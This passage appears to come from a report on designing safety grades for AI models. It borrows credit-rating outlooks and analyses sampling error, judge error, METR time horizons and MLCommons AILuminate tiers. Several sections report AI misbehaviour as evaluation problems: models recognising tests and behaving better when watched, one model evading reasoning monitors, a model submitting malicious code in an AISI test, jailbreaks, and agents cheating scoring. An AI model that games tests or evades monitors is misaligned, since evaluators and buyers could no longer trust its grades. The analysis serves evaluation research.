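Grades tended to move in the direction the label indicated, and a review was a stronger sign of a change than an outlook. But more than half of the negative outlooks ended without a downgrade, and 31 percent of the stable ones ended with a change of grade. These percentages don't test S&P's one-in-three rule, because the outlooks lasted for varying lengths of time and the rule isn't Moody's.

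Outlooks also help to predict defaults. Hamilton lowered ratings by one notch for a negative outlook and two for a review for downgrade, and raised them by the same amounts for the positive equivalents. In S&P's notation, a BBB with a negative outlook becomes a BBB-, and a BBB on review for downgrade becomes a BB+. These adjustments raised the accuracy ratio over five years from 66.2 to 71.1 percent. Hamilton had earlier studied outlooks with Richard Cantor in a 2004 paper for Moody's. According to the agency's summary of its research from those years, borrowers with a negative outlook defaulted about as often as those with a stable outlook one notch lower, and borrowers on review for downgrade about as often as those two notches lower.

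Sources disagree about how much the adjustment helps. Moody's called the gain in accuracy substantial, while Altman and Rijken found that default prediction improved "only slightly", especially over short periods. They thought outlooks could separate risks about twice as well if agencies standardised what each label meant. An improvement of five points over five years seems useful to measure, but it doesn't greatly change what the letters convey.

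In 2020, Moody's proposed a weaker rule for its ratings of collateralized loan obligations, which are securities backed by bundles of company loans. It had been making the same downward adjustments as Hamilton, but now proposed lowering a grade by one notch for a review for downgrade and ignoring outlooks. Its evidence came from a different test, which measured how far the adjusted grade was from the actual grade once the outlook or review had ended. Leaving every grade unchanged gave an average error of 0.78 notches, compared with 1.04 for Hamilton's rule. This is consistent with Hamilton. Because 54 percent of negative outlooks end without a downgrade, "no change" is the best single guess about the letter, but the other 46 percent can still include many of the future defaulters.

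How strong a warning a label gives also depends on how the agency uses it. In Hamilton's data, borrowers with negative outlooks defaulted more often overall than those on review for downgrade, although a review is supposed to be the more serious warning. Moody's often skipped the review for its weakest borrowers. Among those rated Caa, its equivalent of CCC, 47.4 percent had a negative outlook and only 5.8 percent were on review for downgrade. An AI grader that reserved reviews for well-known models could produce the same reversal.

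An outlook can also affect whether the grade changes. Poon and Shen, in *The roles of rating outlooks*, studied S&P's American ratings from 1981 to 2015 and found that negative outlooks prompted some companies to repair their finances. Those that cut debt or raised profits were more likely to keep their grade. One example they give is Microsoft, which received a negative outlook from Moody's in 2016 and was back to stable about 16 months later. *The economic function of credit rating agencies* reports a similar effect for reviews of weak borrowers, which worked as an unwritten agreement to avoid further risk. When a company responds to a warning by repairing its finances and keeps its grade, the warning looks like a false alarm in the table above, so the downgrade rates understate how useful the labels are. AI developers could respond faster than Microsoft did, since a new filter can be added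 in days.

### Two models with a B

The one-in-three rule measures the chance that a grader will change a grade. This chance is a poor guide to whether the grade is right today, as a comparison of two hypothetical models illustrates. Suppose violation rates from 1 to 3 percent earn a B and higher rates earn a C.

Model X committed 2,000 violations in 100,000 test responses, so its rate is almost certainly between 1.9 and 2.1 percent and its B is secure for now. But its developer is about to connect it to a web browser, and the grader thinks there is a 40 percent chance that this will push the rate above 3 percent and lead to a C within a year. Because that chance is more than one in three, Model X gets a negative outlook.

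Model Y had 30 violations in only 1,000 responses. If the responses are independent, its true rate is probably somewhere between 1.9 and 4.1 percent, and the grader thinks a C is as likely to be correct as a B. Nobody plans another large test. The grader puts the chance of one within the year at 10 percent:

chance of regrading = chance that the grade is wrong × chance that new evidence reveals it = 50% × 10% = 5%

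| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Published symbols | B, negative | B, stable |
| Chance that it belongs in C today | Almost 0% | 50% |
| Chance of regrading within a year | 40% | 5% |
| Chance that it belongs in C in a year | 40% | 50% |

Model Y is more likely than the other model to deserve a C, both today and a year from now, even though it looks more settled. The grader followed S&P's rule correctly for both, but a buyer will naturally take "stable" as a sign of confidence in the B.

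This problem is smaller for bonds because new evidence keeps arriving. Listed companies publish accounts several times a year and agencies monitor them continually, so a doubt about today's grade tends to be resolved, with or without a rating change, within the period that the outlook covers. AI models have no equivalent of these regular accounts. If nobody runs another test, a doubt about Model Y's grade can remain for the model's lifetime.

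### Could a review express the doubt?

S&P's rules suggest putting Model Y on review. The agency uses CreditWatch when something unexpected has happened and it needs more information to judge the grade. It sometimes skips the one-in-two test because the uncertainty is so great. A review can therefore show that the agency currently lacks information, and "B, on review for downgrade" would warn buyers of Model Y.

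Putting a grade on review works only if the missing information is on its way. S&P normally finishes a review within 90 days, and it says that not every gap in its information leads to a review. Reviews usually follow an event, such as a merger, but nothing has happened to Model Y. There was already little evidence for its B when the grade was given. If the grader put Model Y on review without arranging a test, it would still have only the same 1,000 responses after 90 days. It would then have to confirm the B with no new reason to believe it, or extend the review indefinitely.

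The grader could commit to running its own test. A large enough test within 90 days would raise the chance of regrading from 5 percent to about 50 percent, which meets S&P's threshold for a review. A negative outlook requires a one-in-three chance of regrading, so Model Y would get one if the chance of such a test within a year were at least two in three. A review or an outlook can therefore reflect present doubt about a grade once someone has arranged to resolve it. Until then, a developer that pays for no further testing keeps its stable outlook, which discourages testing. A separate label for confidence in the grade would avoid this problem.

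### What can change when the weights do not

A model's grade can change after release even though its weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same unless the developer trains it further.

| Cause | What it affects | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Better elicitation | Known capability | Shows more danger than testers had found |
| A new jailbreak | Safeguards | Makes them easier to defeat |
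| New tools, such as a browser | Capability and behaviour | Often increases the possible harm |
| A new filter around the model | Safeguards | Usually improves them |
| A revised test or a better judge | Any grade | Can move the grade either way |

Better elicitation differs from the other reasons a grade might change because it reveals what the model could already do. Suppose a model completes 20 percent of a set of hacking tasks before release, and a year later another team gets it to 45 percent by letting it keep notes and try again. A grade based on the 20 percent was too generous from the start. Giving the model a new browser, by contrast, lets it do things it couldn't do before. Either could lead to the same downgrade, but only the browser changes the product the buyer is using.

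When S&P changes its rating criteria, it can put a whole sector on CreditWatch while it works out the effects. An AI grader that revised its test, for example by replacing its judge, could do the same for every model at once, so buyers would know that the change in grading method was the reason for the watch.

Most of these causes lower a model's safety grade. Published jailbreaks remain available to attackers, and testers who find a better way to draw out a capability keep using it. Unless someone repairs the model, its grade will tend to fall as people learn more about it. If 40 percent of unrepaired models lost a grade within a year, S&P's rule would give all of them a negative outlook, and the label would no longer help a buyer choose among them. It would be better to allow for the usual decline when setting the letter grade and reserve the negative outlook for models that seem likely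 to decline faster than usual.

How often grades change would also depend on whether they compare models with each other or with a fixed standard. Moody's notes that relative ratings are stable by design, because a change in conditions that affects everybody need not alter the order. Similarly, a jailbreak that worked equally well on every model could leave every relative grade unchanged. But if an A meant that a model could withstand a week of attacks by an expert team, the same jailbreak might make every A model lose its grade at once.

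### How far ahead to look

A two-year outlook is too long for a model that its developer will replace in eight months. If the grader expects trouble in the second year, the warning will matter to few buyers, because most will have stopped using the model by then. Replacing the model also doesn't count as a change in its grade, so the outlook would lapse and nobody could check whether the forecast was good.

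Shortening the period an outlook covers can change the outlook. If Model X has a 40 percent chance of regrading over a year, and the risk is the same each month, the chance is about 23 percent over six months and 12 percent over three. Under S&P's one-in-three threshold, the model would have a negative outlook over a year but a stable one over six months. To reach that threshold over three months, the yearly chance would have to be about 80 percent. A grader that used S&P's threshold over a much shorter period than S&P does would therefore call almost everything stable.

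For models that a developer runs on its own computers, a six-month outlook with a lower threshold, perhaps a one-in-five chance of a grade change, seems reasonable. Publishing these numbers next to the label matters more than their exact values. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, need a longer period because people may run copies for years after the developer has stopped working on the model, and the developer can't force them to install a new filter.

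A grader could also assign the outlook to the developer. S&P assigns outlooks mainly to companies and governments, which outlast any single bond. A negative outlook on an AI developer would mean that its next model may get a lower grade than its current one. That would help a company about to sign a three-year contract, but would be little use to a hospital deciding whether to keep its current model.

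### Which way is positive?

A positive outlook on a bond always means that the borrower may soon look safer, but the meaning of a positive outlook on an AI grade depends on whether a higher grade stands for more risk or less. Suppose a grader scores a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most capable. A positive outlook would then mean that the score may rise and the model may turn out to be more dangerous. If the grader used letters instead, with A for the lowest risk, the same evidence would call for a negative outlook.

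Writing out the direction, as in "may move to a higher-risk tier", keeps readers from mistaking a warning for praise. This works less well when one grade combines capability with safeguards. Suppose a developer plans to give its model a powerful new tool and a much stronger filter in the same month. The combined grade might go up or down, so the outlook would probably be "developing" under S&P's rules. The grader may be quite sure that both capability and safeguards will increase, but a buyer couldn't learn this from the label. That matters to a buyer who needs to know how much harm the model could do if someone got past the filter.

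## Uncertainty about what a model can do now

Model Y's B rested on only 1,000 test responses, and under S&P's rules buyers would not learn this from an outlook unless somebody had already arranged another test. Uncertainty from a small sample is the easiest kind to handle because evaluators can calculate it with a formula. Running more test items does not remove other kinds of uncertainty. For example, the evaluators may have failed to draw out what the model can do, or the test may have little to do with the danger.

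### Sampling error

Sampling error is the gap between a model's score on the items in a test and its score on all the similar items that the evaluators might have used. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a random draw from a vast unseen population. If every response either passes or fails, the typical size of the gap, called the standard error, is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

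where p is the share of failures and n is the number of responses. A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score. For Model Y, with p = 0.03 and n = 1,000, the standard error is 0.54 percentage points, which gives the interval of 1.9 to 4.1 percent. Halving the error takes four times as many responses. To measure a 3 percent rate to within half a point either way, an evaluator needs about 4,500.

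The formula assumes that the items are independent, and often they are not. Evaluators may write one harmful request and reword it ten ways, or translate it into ten languages. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others, so ten versions provide less information than ten separate requests. Miller's correction adds a term for items that belong to the same group, or cluster:

clustered error² = standard error² + (1 ÷ n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

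Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two items in the same cluster, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers every such ordered pair. If all clusters have m items and the scores within them have a correlation of r, the correction multiplies the standard error by about √(1 + (m − 1) × r). Suppose Model Y's responses came from 100 requests, each worded ten ways, with a correlation of 0.3. The multiplier is then 1.9, and the interval widens to between 1 and 5 percent. When Miller applied the correction to real results from Anthropic's models, the standard error grew by a tenth on one reading test and tripled on another.

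The formula fails when a model makes no mistakes at all. With p = 0 the standard error is also 0, as if a clean record proved that the model never fails. A better approach is to ask how high the failure rate could be and still leave a reasonable chance of a clean record. A model that fails at rate p gets through n independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for p gives

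95% upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Zero failures in 300 trials therefore leave an upper bound of 1 percent. A chatbot that received a million such requests could have that record and still fail 10,000 times. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean trials, and rewordings of the same request don't count in full.

### Variation from run to run

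A model's score also changes when evaluators repeat the same test. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing models, warns that a model can differ from itself across two tests by more than the reported gap between two different models. Miller separates this variation from the luck of which items the evaluators chose:

variance of the score = (variance between items + average variance within an item ÷ K) ÷ n

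Running each item more than once reduces only the variance within items, which comes from the model answering the same item differently each time. Suppose the model's chance of success on each item is spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Compared with one run per item, two runs cut the total variance by a third and six runs cut it by five-ninths, but no number of runs could cut it by more than two-thirds. Some evaluators reduce the randomness by changing the model's settings, but Miller advises against this, partly because it alters the behaviour under test.

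METR, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, runs each of its software tasks six times, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model's runs on the same task usually have the same result. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. In 83 percent of cases, all of a model's runs on a task had the same result, compared with about 60 percent if the runs had been independent and the fitted success rates correct. Adding a new task therefore usually improves an estimate of average performance more than rerunning an old one.

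Safety testers also care about individual test items. Suppose a model gives full instructions for one weapon in 1 of every 50 attempts. An evaluator who ran that request six times would have only an 11 percent chance of seeing this happen, and six runs without it would leave an upper bound of 39 percent on how often it happens. The evaluator needs hundreds of runs of that item, even if they barely improve the estimate of the average across items.

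### Mistakes by the judge

Evaluators who know how often the judge catches violations and how often it raises false alarms can correct the violation rate it reports:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

The judge in the earlier example caught 90 percent of violations and wrongly flagged 1 percent of acceptable responses, so its reported violation rate of 3.67 percent corrects to (3.67 − 1) ÷ (90 − 1), or 3 percent. But evaluators estimate the judge's error rates by having people check a sample of its decisions, and a small sample makes those estimates imprecise. If the false-alarm rate could be from 0.5 to 1.5 percent, the true violation rate could be from about 2.5 to 3.5 percent, enough to change a grade if the boundary is at 3 percent. Narrowing that range requires more human checks, not more test responses. It takes about 1,500 checks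 of acceptable responses to measure a 1 percent false-alarm rate to within half a percentage point.

An agent can also sometimes pass automatic scoring by cheating. METR uses AI models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, and several people review the flagged runs before METR settles the scores.

### METR's time horizons, and tests that become too easy

METR's 50 percent time horizon is probably the best-known measurement of an AI capability that comes with an interval. It is the length of task at which a model should succeed half the time, with length measured by how long a human expert would need. The horizon therefore measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the model spends on it.

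METR first pays skilled people to attempt its tasks and averages their successful times. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

In this equation, p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a human takes, a reflects the model's ability, and b sets how fast success declines as tasks get longer. At a 50 percent chance the left side is zero, so the horizon is the value of t for which log₂(t) = a ÷ b. Estimating the horizon accurately requires tasks that the model can do and many that it can't.

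By early 2026 METR was short of tasks that the best models couldn't do. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in its January suite took people eight hours or more, and METR (2026) acknowledged that the newest models failed relatively few of the tasks. In March, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that she did not take the specific number literally.

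The top of that interval is more than twelve times the bottom. Horizons had been doubling about every 196 days since 2019, so the interval spans nearly two years of progress at that pace. If a grader had set boundaries at 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 hours, the interval would overlap five tiers, but the published grade would show only the 8-to-16-hour tier. The interval extends much further above the estimate than below it. METR had plenty of evidence that the model could do short tasks and very little about where it would start to fail.

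METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite. In June it ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities, but it could not set one (METR, 2026). The model still made some poor choices, and METR judged that it probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks. That judgement may well be right, but it relied on evidence beyond the test scores.

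When a test is too easy, assumptions about harder tests can determine the result. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tries to measure how long a task OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can do without writing out its reasoning. On tasks with very short answers, the first estimate was 150 minutes, but the suite lacked long tasks and Astra had reached the ceiling on ten of the shorter benchmarks. The analysis then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. The estimate fell to about 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. The assumption is plausible, but it lowered the estimate by a factor of about eight without any new data from the model.

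The obvious remedy is longer tasks, which the strongest models can still fail, and METR added some in its update of November 20, 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes models' abilities as getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. But the longer tasks make the scale itself less certain, because most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. In the older suite, METR lacked valid human timings for 29 percent of the tasks.

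In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's calculation to include the uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The models' intervals widened by only 14 percent. But if all the recorded times were too long or too short by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would move by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, so the trend is much better known than any one model's position on it. Knowing the position precisely would be more useful to a grader, because a grade applies to one model.

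Choices in the analysis also matter, and they matter more as the tests become too easy. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, and the correction lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and those of earlier models by less. Nguyen and Fithian let the curve bend and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Some of their estimates for older models fell outside METR's published 95 percent intervals. Such intervals usually don't account for the possibility that the calculation has the wrong form.

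### Abilities that testers fail to draw out

A capability test gives a lower bound on what a model can do. A model that breaks into a practice network has the ability to do so, but one that fails may be too weak, may have had a poor prompt, the wrong tools or too little time, or may have refused to try.

Adding more tasks to a test narrows the interval but doesn't fix a weak method, so it can make a wrong answer look more reliable. In the earlier example, a model completed 20 percent of a set of hacking tasks for one team and 45 percent for another. With 1,000 independent tasks, the first team could publish an interval of 17.5 to 22.5 percent. That interval would be correct for the team's own method, but its 20 percent result would still be less than half of what the second team showed the model could do.

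METR tries to reduce the problem by practising on a small separate set of tasks. It chooses the software that connects the model to its tools, fixes failures unrelated to ability, and later checks whether the model's token limit was high enough. Outside evaluators often have little time for this. For Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, METR (2026) had access for 10 business days, tested capabilities on five tasks and called its evaluation preliminary.

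Evaluators can't calculate how much ability they have missed, but they can check whether extra effort still raises the score. If a second week of work raises a model's score from 20 to 30 percent, the first week's figure was too low and the second week's probably is too. If three teams using different methods all stop near 20 percent, the model is less likely to be capable of much more, though a fourth team could still get a much higher score.

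### Attackers who adapt

Tests of safeguards have a similar weakness. A fixed list of attack prompts measures how well a model resists attackers who don't adapt, but real attackers read a refusal and change the prompt. In one study by PRISM Eval, a company that tests models by attacking them, prompt effectiveness rose from 8 percent to 78 percent in fewer than five steps.

An evaluator who had stopped at 8 percent could have run 1,000 fixed prompts and reported an interval of roughly 6 to 10 percent. More prompts of the same kind would have narrowed the interval, but the figure would still have been of little use to anyone facing a persistent attacker. A letter grade defined by the attack that a model withstands, such as a week's work by a paid expert team, at least shows how much effort the result covers. It still doesn't show how the model would fare against attackers with more time or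 a new method.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is in a test and not in ordinary use. It matters when the model behaves differently as a result. A simple formula gives the effect on a violation rate:

measured rate = w × rate when aware + (1 − w) × rate when unaware

where w is the share of test items that the model recognises. Suppose a model recognises 60 percent of the items and behaves perfectly on them, but breaks the standard in 5 percent of its other responses. The evaluators will measure 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 5 = 2 percent. With the boundary at 3 percent, the model gets a B for its tests and deserves a C for its conduct with real users. A bigger test would make the evaluators surer of the 2 percent.

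Evidence from late 2026 suggests that models are recognising tests more often. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety document published with the model, reported more signs that the model recognised it was being evaluated. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this finding in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026). The system card also reported that in some tests the model was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. This makes the usual check for test awareness less dependable, because evaluators rely partly on reading that reasoning, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it there.

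The UK AI Security Institute ran into the difficulty while investigating a July 2026 test in which Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that when the Institute replayed the scenario with newer Claude models, they attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. The lower attack rate could mean that the newer models behave better, that they recognise the test, or some of each, and the rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

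Awareness of being tested could also make a model look worse than it is, if it attacks freely because it believes the situation is an exercise. The institute's replay offers some evidence against this explanation for Mythos 5, because telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate.

### Whether the test stands for the danger

Validity is the degree to which a test measures what its users care about. The time humans need to complete a task, for example, is only a stand-in for its difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that this time predicts AI success well across METR's software tasks as a whole, but they cite earlier METR work in which it predicted success poorly on video-understanding tasks.

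Comparisons with ordinary work show how large the gap can be. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its staff's work. None met its standard for employees, including the two with the highest scores on its capability index. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with internal data from two developers. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. In Faisal's summary, the internal horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google.

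Those ratios are larger than the twelvefold spread of Opus 4.6's interval, so a reader who relied on the interval for the length of real work a model can handle could be wrong by far more than its width. The comparison is rough because Naam derived the METR-style figures from scores on another index, and the companies' tasks may include some that nobody could have finished. METR also never offered its horizons as a measure of all office work. It warns that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs and suit someone new to a project.

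A test can overstate or understate how dangerous a model's abilities are. A model may answer every exam question on virology but be little help to an amateur whose cell cultures keep dying. An experienced hacker, meanwhile, may find a model very useful even if it can't complete a cyberattack without occasional correction. Evaluators could learn more from trials in which people attempt realistic work with and without the model, but for the worst dangers they can't let participants complete the task.

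### Hazards that nobody tested

Coverage is the share of relevant hazards that an evaluation tests. An untested hazard has zero weight in the model's score. If a grader tests twelve hazards and the model's worst fault belongs to a thirteenth, the grade is the same as if the fault didn't exist.

Even careful evaluations leave out large areas. METR evaluated whether Opus 5.5 would greatly speed up AI research at Anthropic. It stated that it had not tried to assess the model's alignment (whether its aims and conduct match what its developers intend) or to verify compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies. A buyer who heard only that METR had evaluated the model could easily assume that the evaluation covered these too.

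Nobody can calculate an uncertainty interval for unknown hazards. A grader could get a partial idea of how much its tests miss by checking how many of the past year's incidents fell outside its test categories. If 30 of 100 did, the tests missed a good deal. This check works for harms that happen often, but not for a rare catastrophe of a kind that hasn't occurred yet.

### Found weak, or barely tested

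Suppose a grader rates models on their ability to carry out cyberattacks, with A for the least dangerous. Three teams spend four months on one model, try everything they can think of, and never get it to complete more than 5 percent of the tasks. A single team spends ten days on a second model and also gets 5 percent. If the grade depends only on the score, both models receive an A, and readers can't tell from the letter that the first model was tested much more thoroughly.

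The best objection to the claim, and a strong one, is that a cautious grader could lower the grade of the barely tested model, say to a C. The letter would then reflect the amount of evidence as well as the result, and a developer who wanted the A back would have to pay for more testing. The lower grade would also protect a buyer who reads only the letter. Where a mistake could kill people, it is sensible to treat an unknown ability as a dangerous one.

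But the C now has two meanings. Some models get it because testers found that they could carry out attacks, and others because nobody has found out whether they can. If a grader sets each grade by the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate, a model with no failures in 30 trials has a bound of about 10 percent, by the 3 ÷ n rule. So does a model with 270 failures in 3,000 trials, a measured rate of 9 percent. The two would get the same grade, although it makes sense to run more trials on the first and to repair the second or choose another model.

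The grader also has to decide how much to deduct. For sampling error, the grader can use the upper bound, but there is no formula for how many notches to deduct when elicitation lasted ten days instead of four months, or when the model recognised some unknown share of its tests. Two careful graders could choose different deductions from the same evidence, and a reader who saw only their letters couldn't tell whether they disagreed about the model or about how cautious to be. Lowering the grade is therefore a good rule for deciding under doubt, but the lowered grade doesn't show how much doubt there was.

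The symbols differ in which of these doubts they can carry.

| Source of uncertainty | Grade | Outlook | Interval | What still needs words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | Only as a deduction, by grading the upper bound | Only if a larger test is due | Yes, after correcting for clusters | Number of independent items |
| Run-to-run variation | Only as a deduction | Only if more runs are due | Yes | Runs per item, and any rare severe failure |
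| Judge error | Can use the corrected rate, but not show the doubt | Only if a better judge or more checking is due | Yes, if people have checked enough decisions | How the evaluators checked the judge |
| Elicitation | Only as a deduction of arbitrary size | Only if further testing is likely | No; the score is a lower bound | Time, tools and methods used |
| Adaptive attack | Partly, if its definition names the attacker's effort | Yes, if new attacks are likely to change the grade | Only for the kind of attack tested | Who attacked, and for how long |
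| Evaluation awareness | Only as a deduction of arbitrary size | Only if a more realistic test is due | Rarely; it needs the rate in real use | Signs that the model recognised the test |
| Validity | Only as a deduction of arbitrary size | Only if a study of real use is due | Rarely; it needs results from real use | What the test stands for, and how well |
| Coverage | Only as a deduction of arbitrary size | Only if tests of new hazards are due | No | Which hazards nobody tested |

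## How test scores become a tier: the AILuminate scale

MLCommons publishes the exact rule its AILuminate benchmark uses to turn a violation rate into a tier, so anyone can work out how sampling error or a faulty judge would change the result. The measured rate alone decides the tier, with no adjustment for uncertainty, even when the rate is only just inside the boundary.

### From responses to a grade

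An official test has 12,000 confidential prompts, 1,000 in each of 12 hazard categories such as violent crime, privacy and suicide. Some prompts ask for harmful material outright, and others use a simple pretext, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. Several AI models act together as the judge and mark each response. *AILuminate* calls the violation rate S and divides it by the score of a reference model:

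S* = S of the tested model ÷ S of the reference model

| Grade | Rule | Range if the reference scores 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | S of at most 0.1% | 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | S* of at most 0.5 | Above 0.1%, up to 1% |
| Good | S* between 0.5 and 1.5 | Between 1% and 3% |
| Fair | S* from 1.5 to below 3 | From 3% to below 6% |
| Poor | S* of 3 or more | 6% or more |

If the reference violation rate is 2 percent, a model with a rate of 2.9 percent has an S* of 1.45 and gets a Good, while a model at 3.1 percent has an S* of 1.55 and gets a Fair. A model at 1.1 percent also gets a Good, although it breaks the standard well under half as often as the model at 2.9 percent.

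The same rule grades each hazard on its 1,000 prompts. Because every hazard has the same number of prompts, each counts equally toward the overall grade. The 2024 trial version divided its prompts much less evenly, with 1,810 on suicide and self-harm and 27,250 on hate, according to MLCommons' *AI Safety v0.5 Benchmark Report*. The trial version also used different labels, ranging from High Risk to Low Risk.

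### How MLCommons chooses the reference

MLCommons bases the reference on models that anyone can download, with fewer than 15 billion weights and relatively open licences. It takes the two best performers and uses the worse of their scores, which guarantees that at least two such models earn a Good or better.

Using the worse score made the scale much more lenient. Google's Gemma 2 9b, which is small enough to qualify, got a Very Good in English, so its violation rate was at most half the reference's. If MLCommons had used the better score, every model's S* would have at least doubled, and any model rated Good with an S* of 0.75 or more would have dropped to Fair or Poor.

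MLCommons uses the worse of the two reference models' scores, chosen separately for each hazard and for the overall result, so a model can be rated Good on every hazard but Fair overall. Suppose there were only two hazards, of equal size. One reference model scores 10 percent on hate and 20 percent on weapons, and the other scores 14 and 12 percent. The hazard references are then 14 and 20 percent, but the overall reference is only 15 percent, the first model's average. A tested model that scores 20.3 percent on hate and 29 percent on weapons has an S* of 1.45 on each, which rates Good, but an overall S* of 1.64, which rates Fair.

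The real references are far above 2 percent. MLCommons' *English (US) official benchmark for general purpose AI chat model (V1.0)*, the detailed report on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, puts the Good tier at 5.6 to 16.7 percent for hate and 12.2 to 36.6 percent for weapons of mass destruction. Dividing the upper boundaries by 1.5 gives references of about 11 and 24 percent. A model could therefore be rated Good on weapons even if the judge flagged more than a third of its responses, though some of those flags would be mistakes.

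### The grades so far

MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists 15 systems graded in English.

| Grade | Systems |
|---|---|
| Excellent | None |
| Very Good | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemma 2 9b, Phi 3.5 MoE |
| Good | Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 3.1 8b, Phi 3.5 Mini; Ministral 8B and Mistral Large, each with an output filter |
| Fair | Ministral 8B and Mistral Large, each without the filter |
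| Poor | OLMo 7b, an older research model that MLCommons included to show how hard the test is |

All these models date from 2024, as do those with grades in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field. The grades therefore can't help a buyer choose among today's leading models. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* counts 109 benchmarked models, but MLCommons withholds names while a version is in development. Developers can also keep their models out of the published results. The French list, also titled *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, omits systems from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA because the companies prohibit benchmarking or asked MLCommons to leave out their results.

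MLCommons has kept the same five tiers while adding other languages and a draft test with jailbreaks, but a model's grade can still differ from one list to another. Gemma 2 9b is rated Very Good in English and Good in French. Mistral Large with its filter is rated Good on MLCommons' English list, but Stanford HAI reports Very Good and does not explain the difference. A buyer who hears only "Very Good" would need to ask which language, benchmark version and filters the grade covers.

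The jailbreak test shows how much the grade also depends on the kind of user. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* covers 39 unnamed systems, and all but four got a lower grade under attack. Five fell from Good to Poor. MLCommons used the same grade boundaries with and without jailbreaks, so these five went from below 23.1 percent to at least 46.3 percent. If it had also attacked the reference and reset the boundaries to match, some systems might have kept their original grades, even though they would have been just as easy to break.

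### Models near a boundary

Suppose a model's true violation rate is 2.9 percent and the reference is 2 percent. With 12,000 independent prompts, the standard error is about 0.15 percentage points. The boundary with Fair is only 0.1 points away, so under a normal approximation, repeating the test with new prompts has about a 26 percent chance of giving a Fair. For a single hazard, with 1,000 prompts, the standard error is 0.53 points and the chance is about 43 percent. If the true rate were 2.9 percent and the reference 2 percent for each of the twelve hazards, the model would get a Fair on about five of them by chance.

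A buyer is in a slightly worse position because nobody knows the true rate. If one test gave 2.9 percent, that result has its own sampling error, which raises the chance that a second test would give a grade of Fair to about 32 percent. The prompts also aren't fully independent, because MLCommons let its suppliers write some as variants of others. If the prompts came in groups of five with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, the 26 percent chance would become 33 percent.

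If the reference is 2 percent and the test uses 12,000 independent prompts, measured scores from 1.2 to 2.7 percent have a 95 percent interval entirely within the Good tier. With 1,000 prompts, only scores from about 1.85 to 2.1 percent do. Sampling error would therefore leave the tier in doubt for most hazard grades of Good, but not for most overall grades of Good.

Sampling error matters less at AILuminate's real rates. The twelve hazard references in the GPT-4o mini report average about 18.7 percent. The overall reference can't be higher than that, because it is one model's average, while the hazard references use the worse model for each hazard. If the overall reference were 18.7 percent, the Good tier would run from about 9 to 28 percent. The standard error near the upper boundary would be about 0.4 points, so sampling error would be likely to change the grade only of models within about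 a point of that boundary. Grades would be stable mainly because the tier is nearly 19 points wide.

The reference score also has sampling error, which affects every model's grade. If a reference with a true rate of 2 percent scored 1.9, the boundary between Good and Fair would drop from 3 to 2.85 percent, and every model that scored between those figures would be graded Fair instead of Good. Retesting those models would not reveal the mistake, because the error would be in the boundary.

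### Boundaries that move and boundaries that stay put

A reference model can also get better. If the reference improves from 2 percent to 1.8 percent, the boundary between Good and Fair drops to 2.7 percent. An unchanged model that still scores 2.9 percent now has an S* of 1.61, so its grade falls from Good to Fair.

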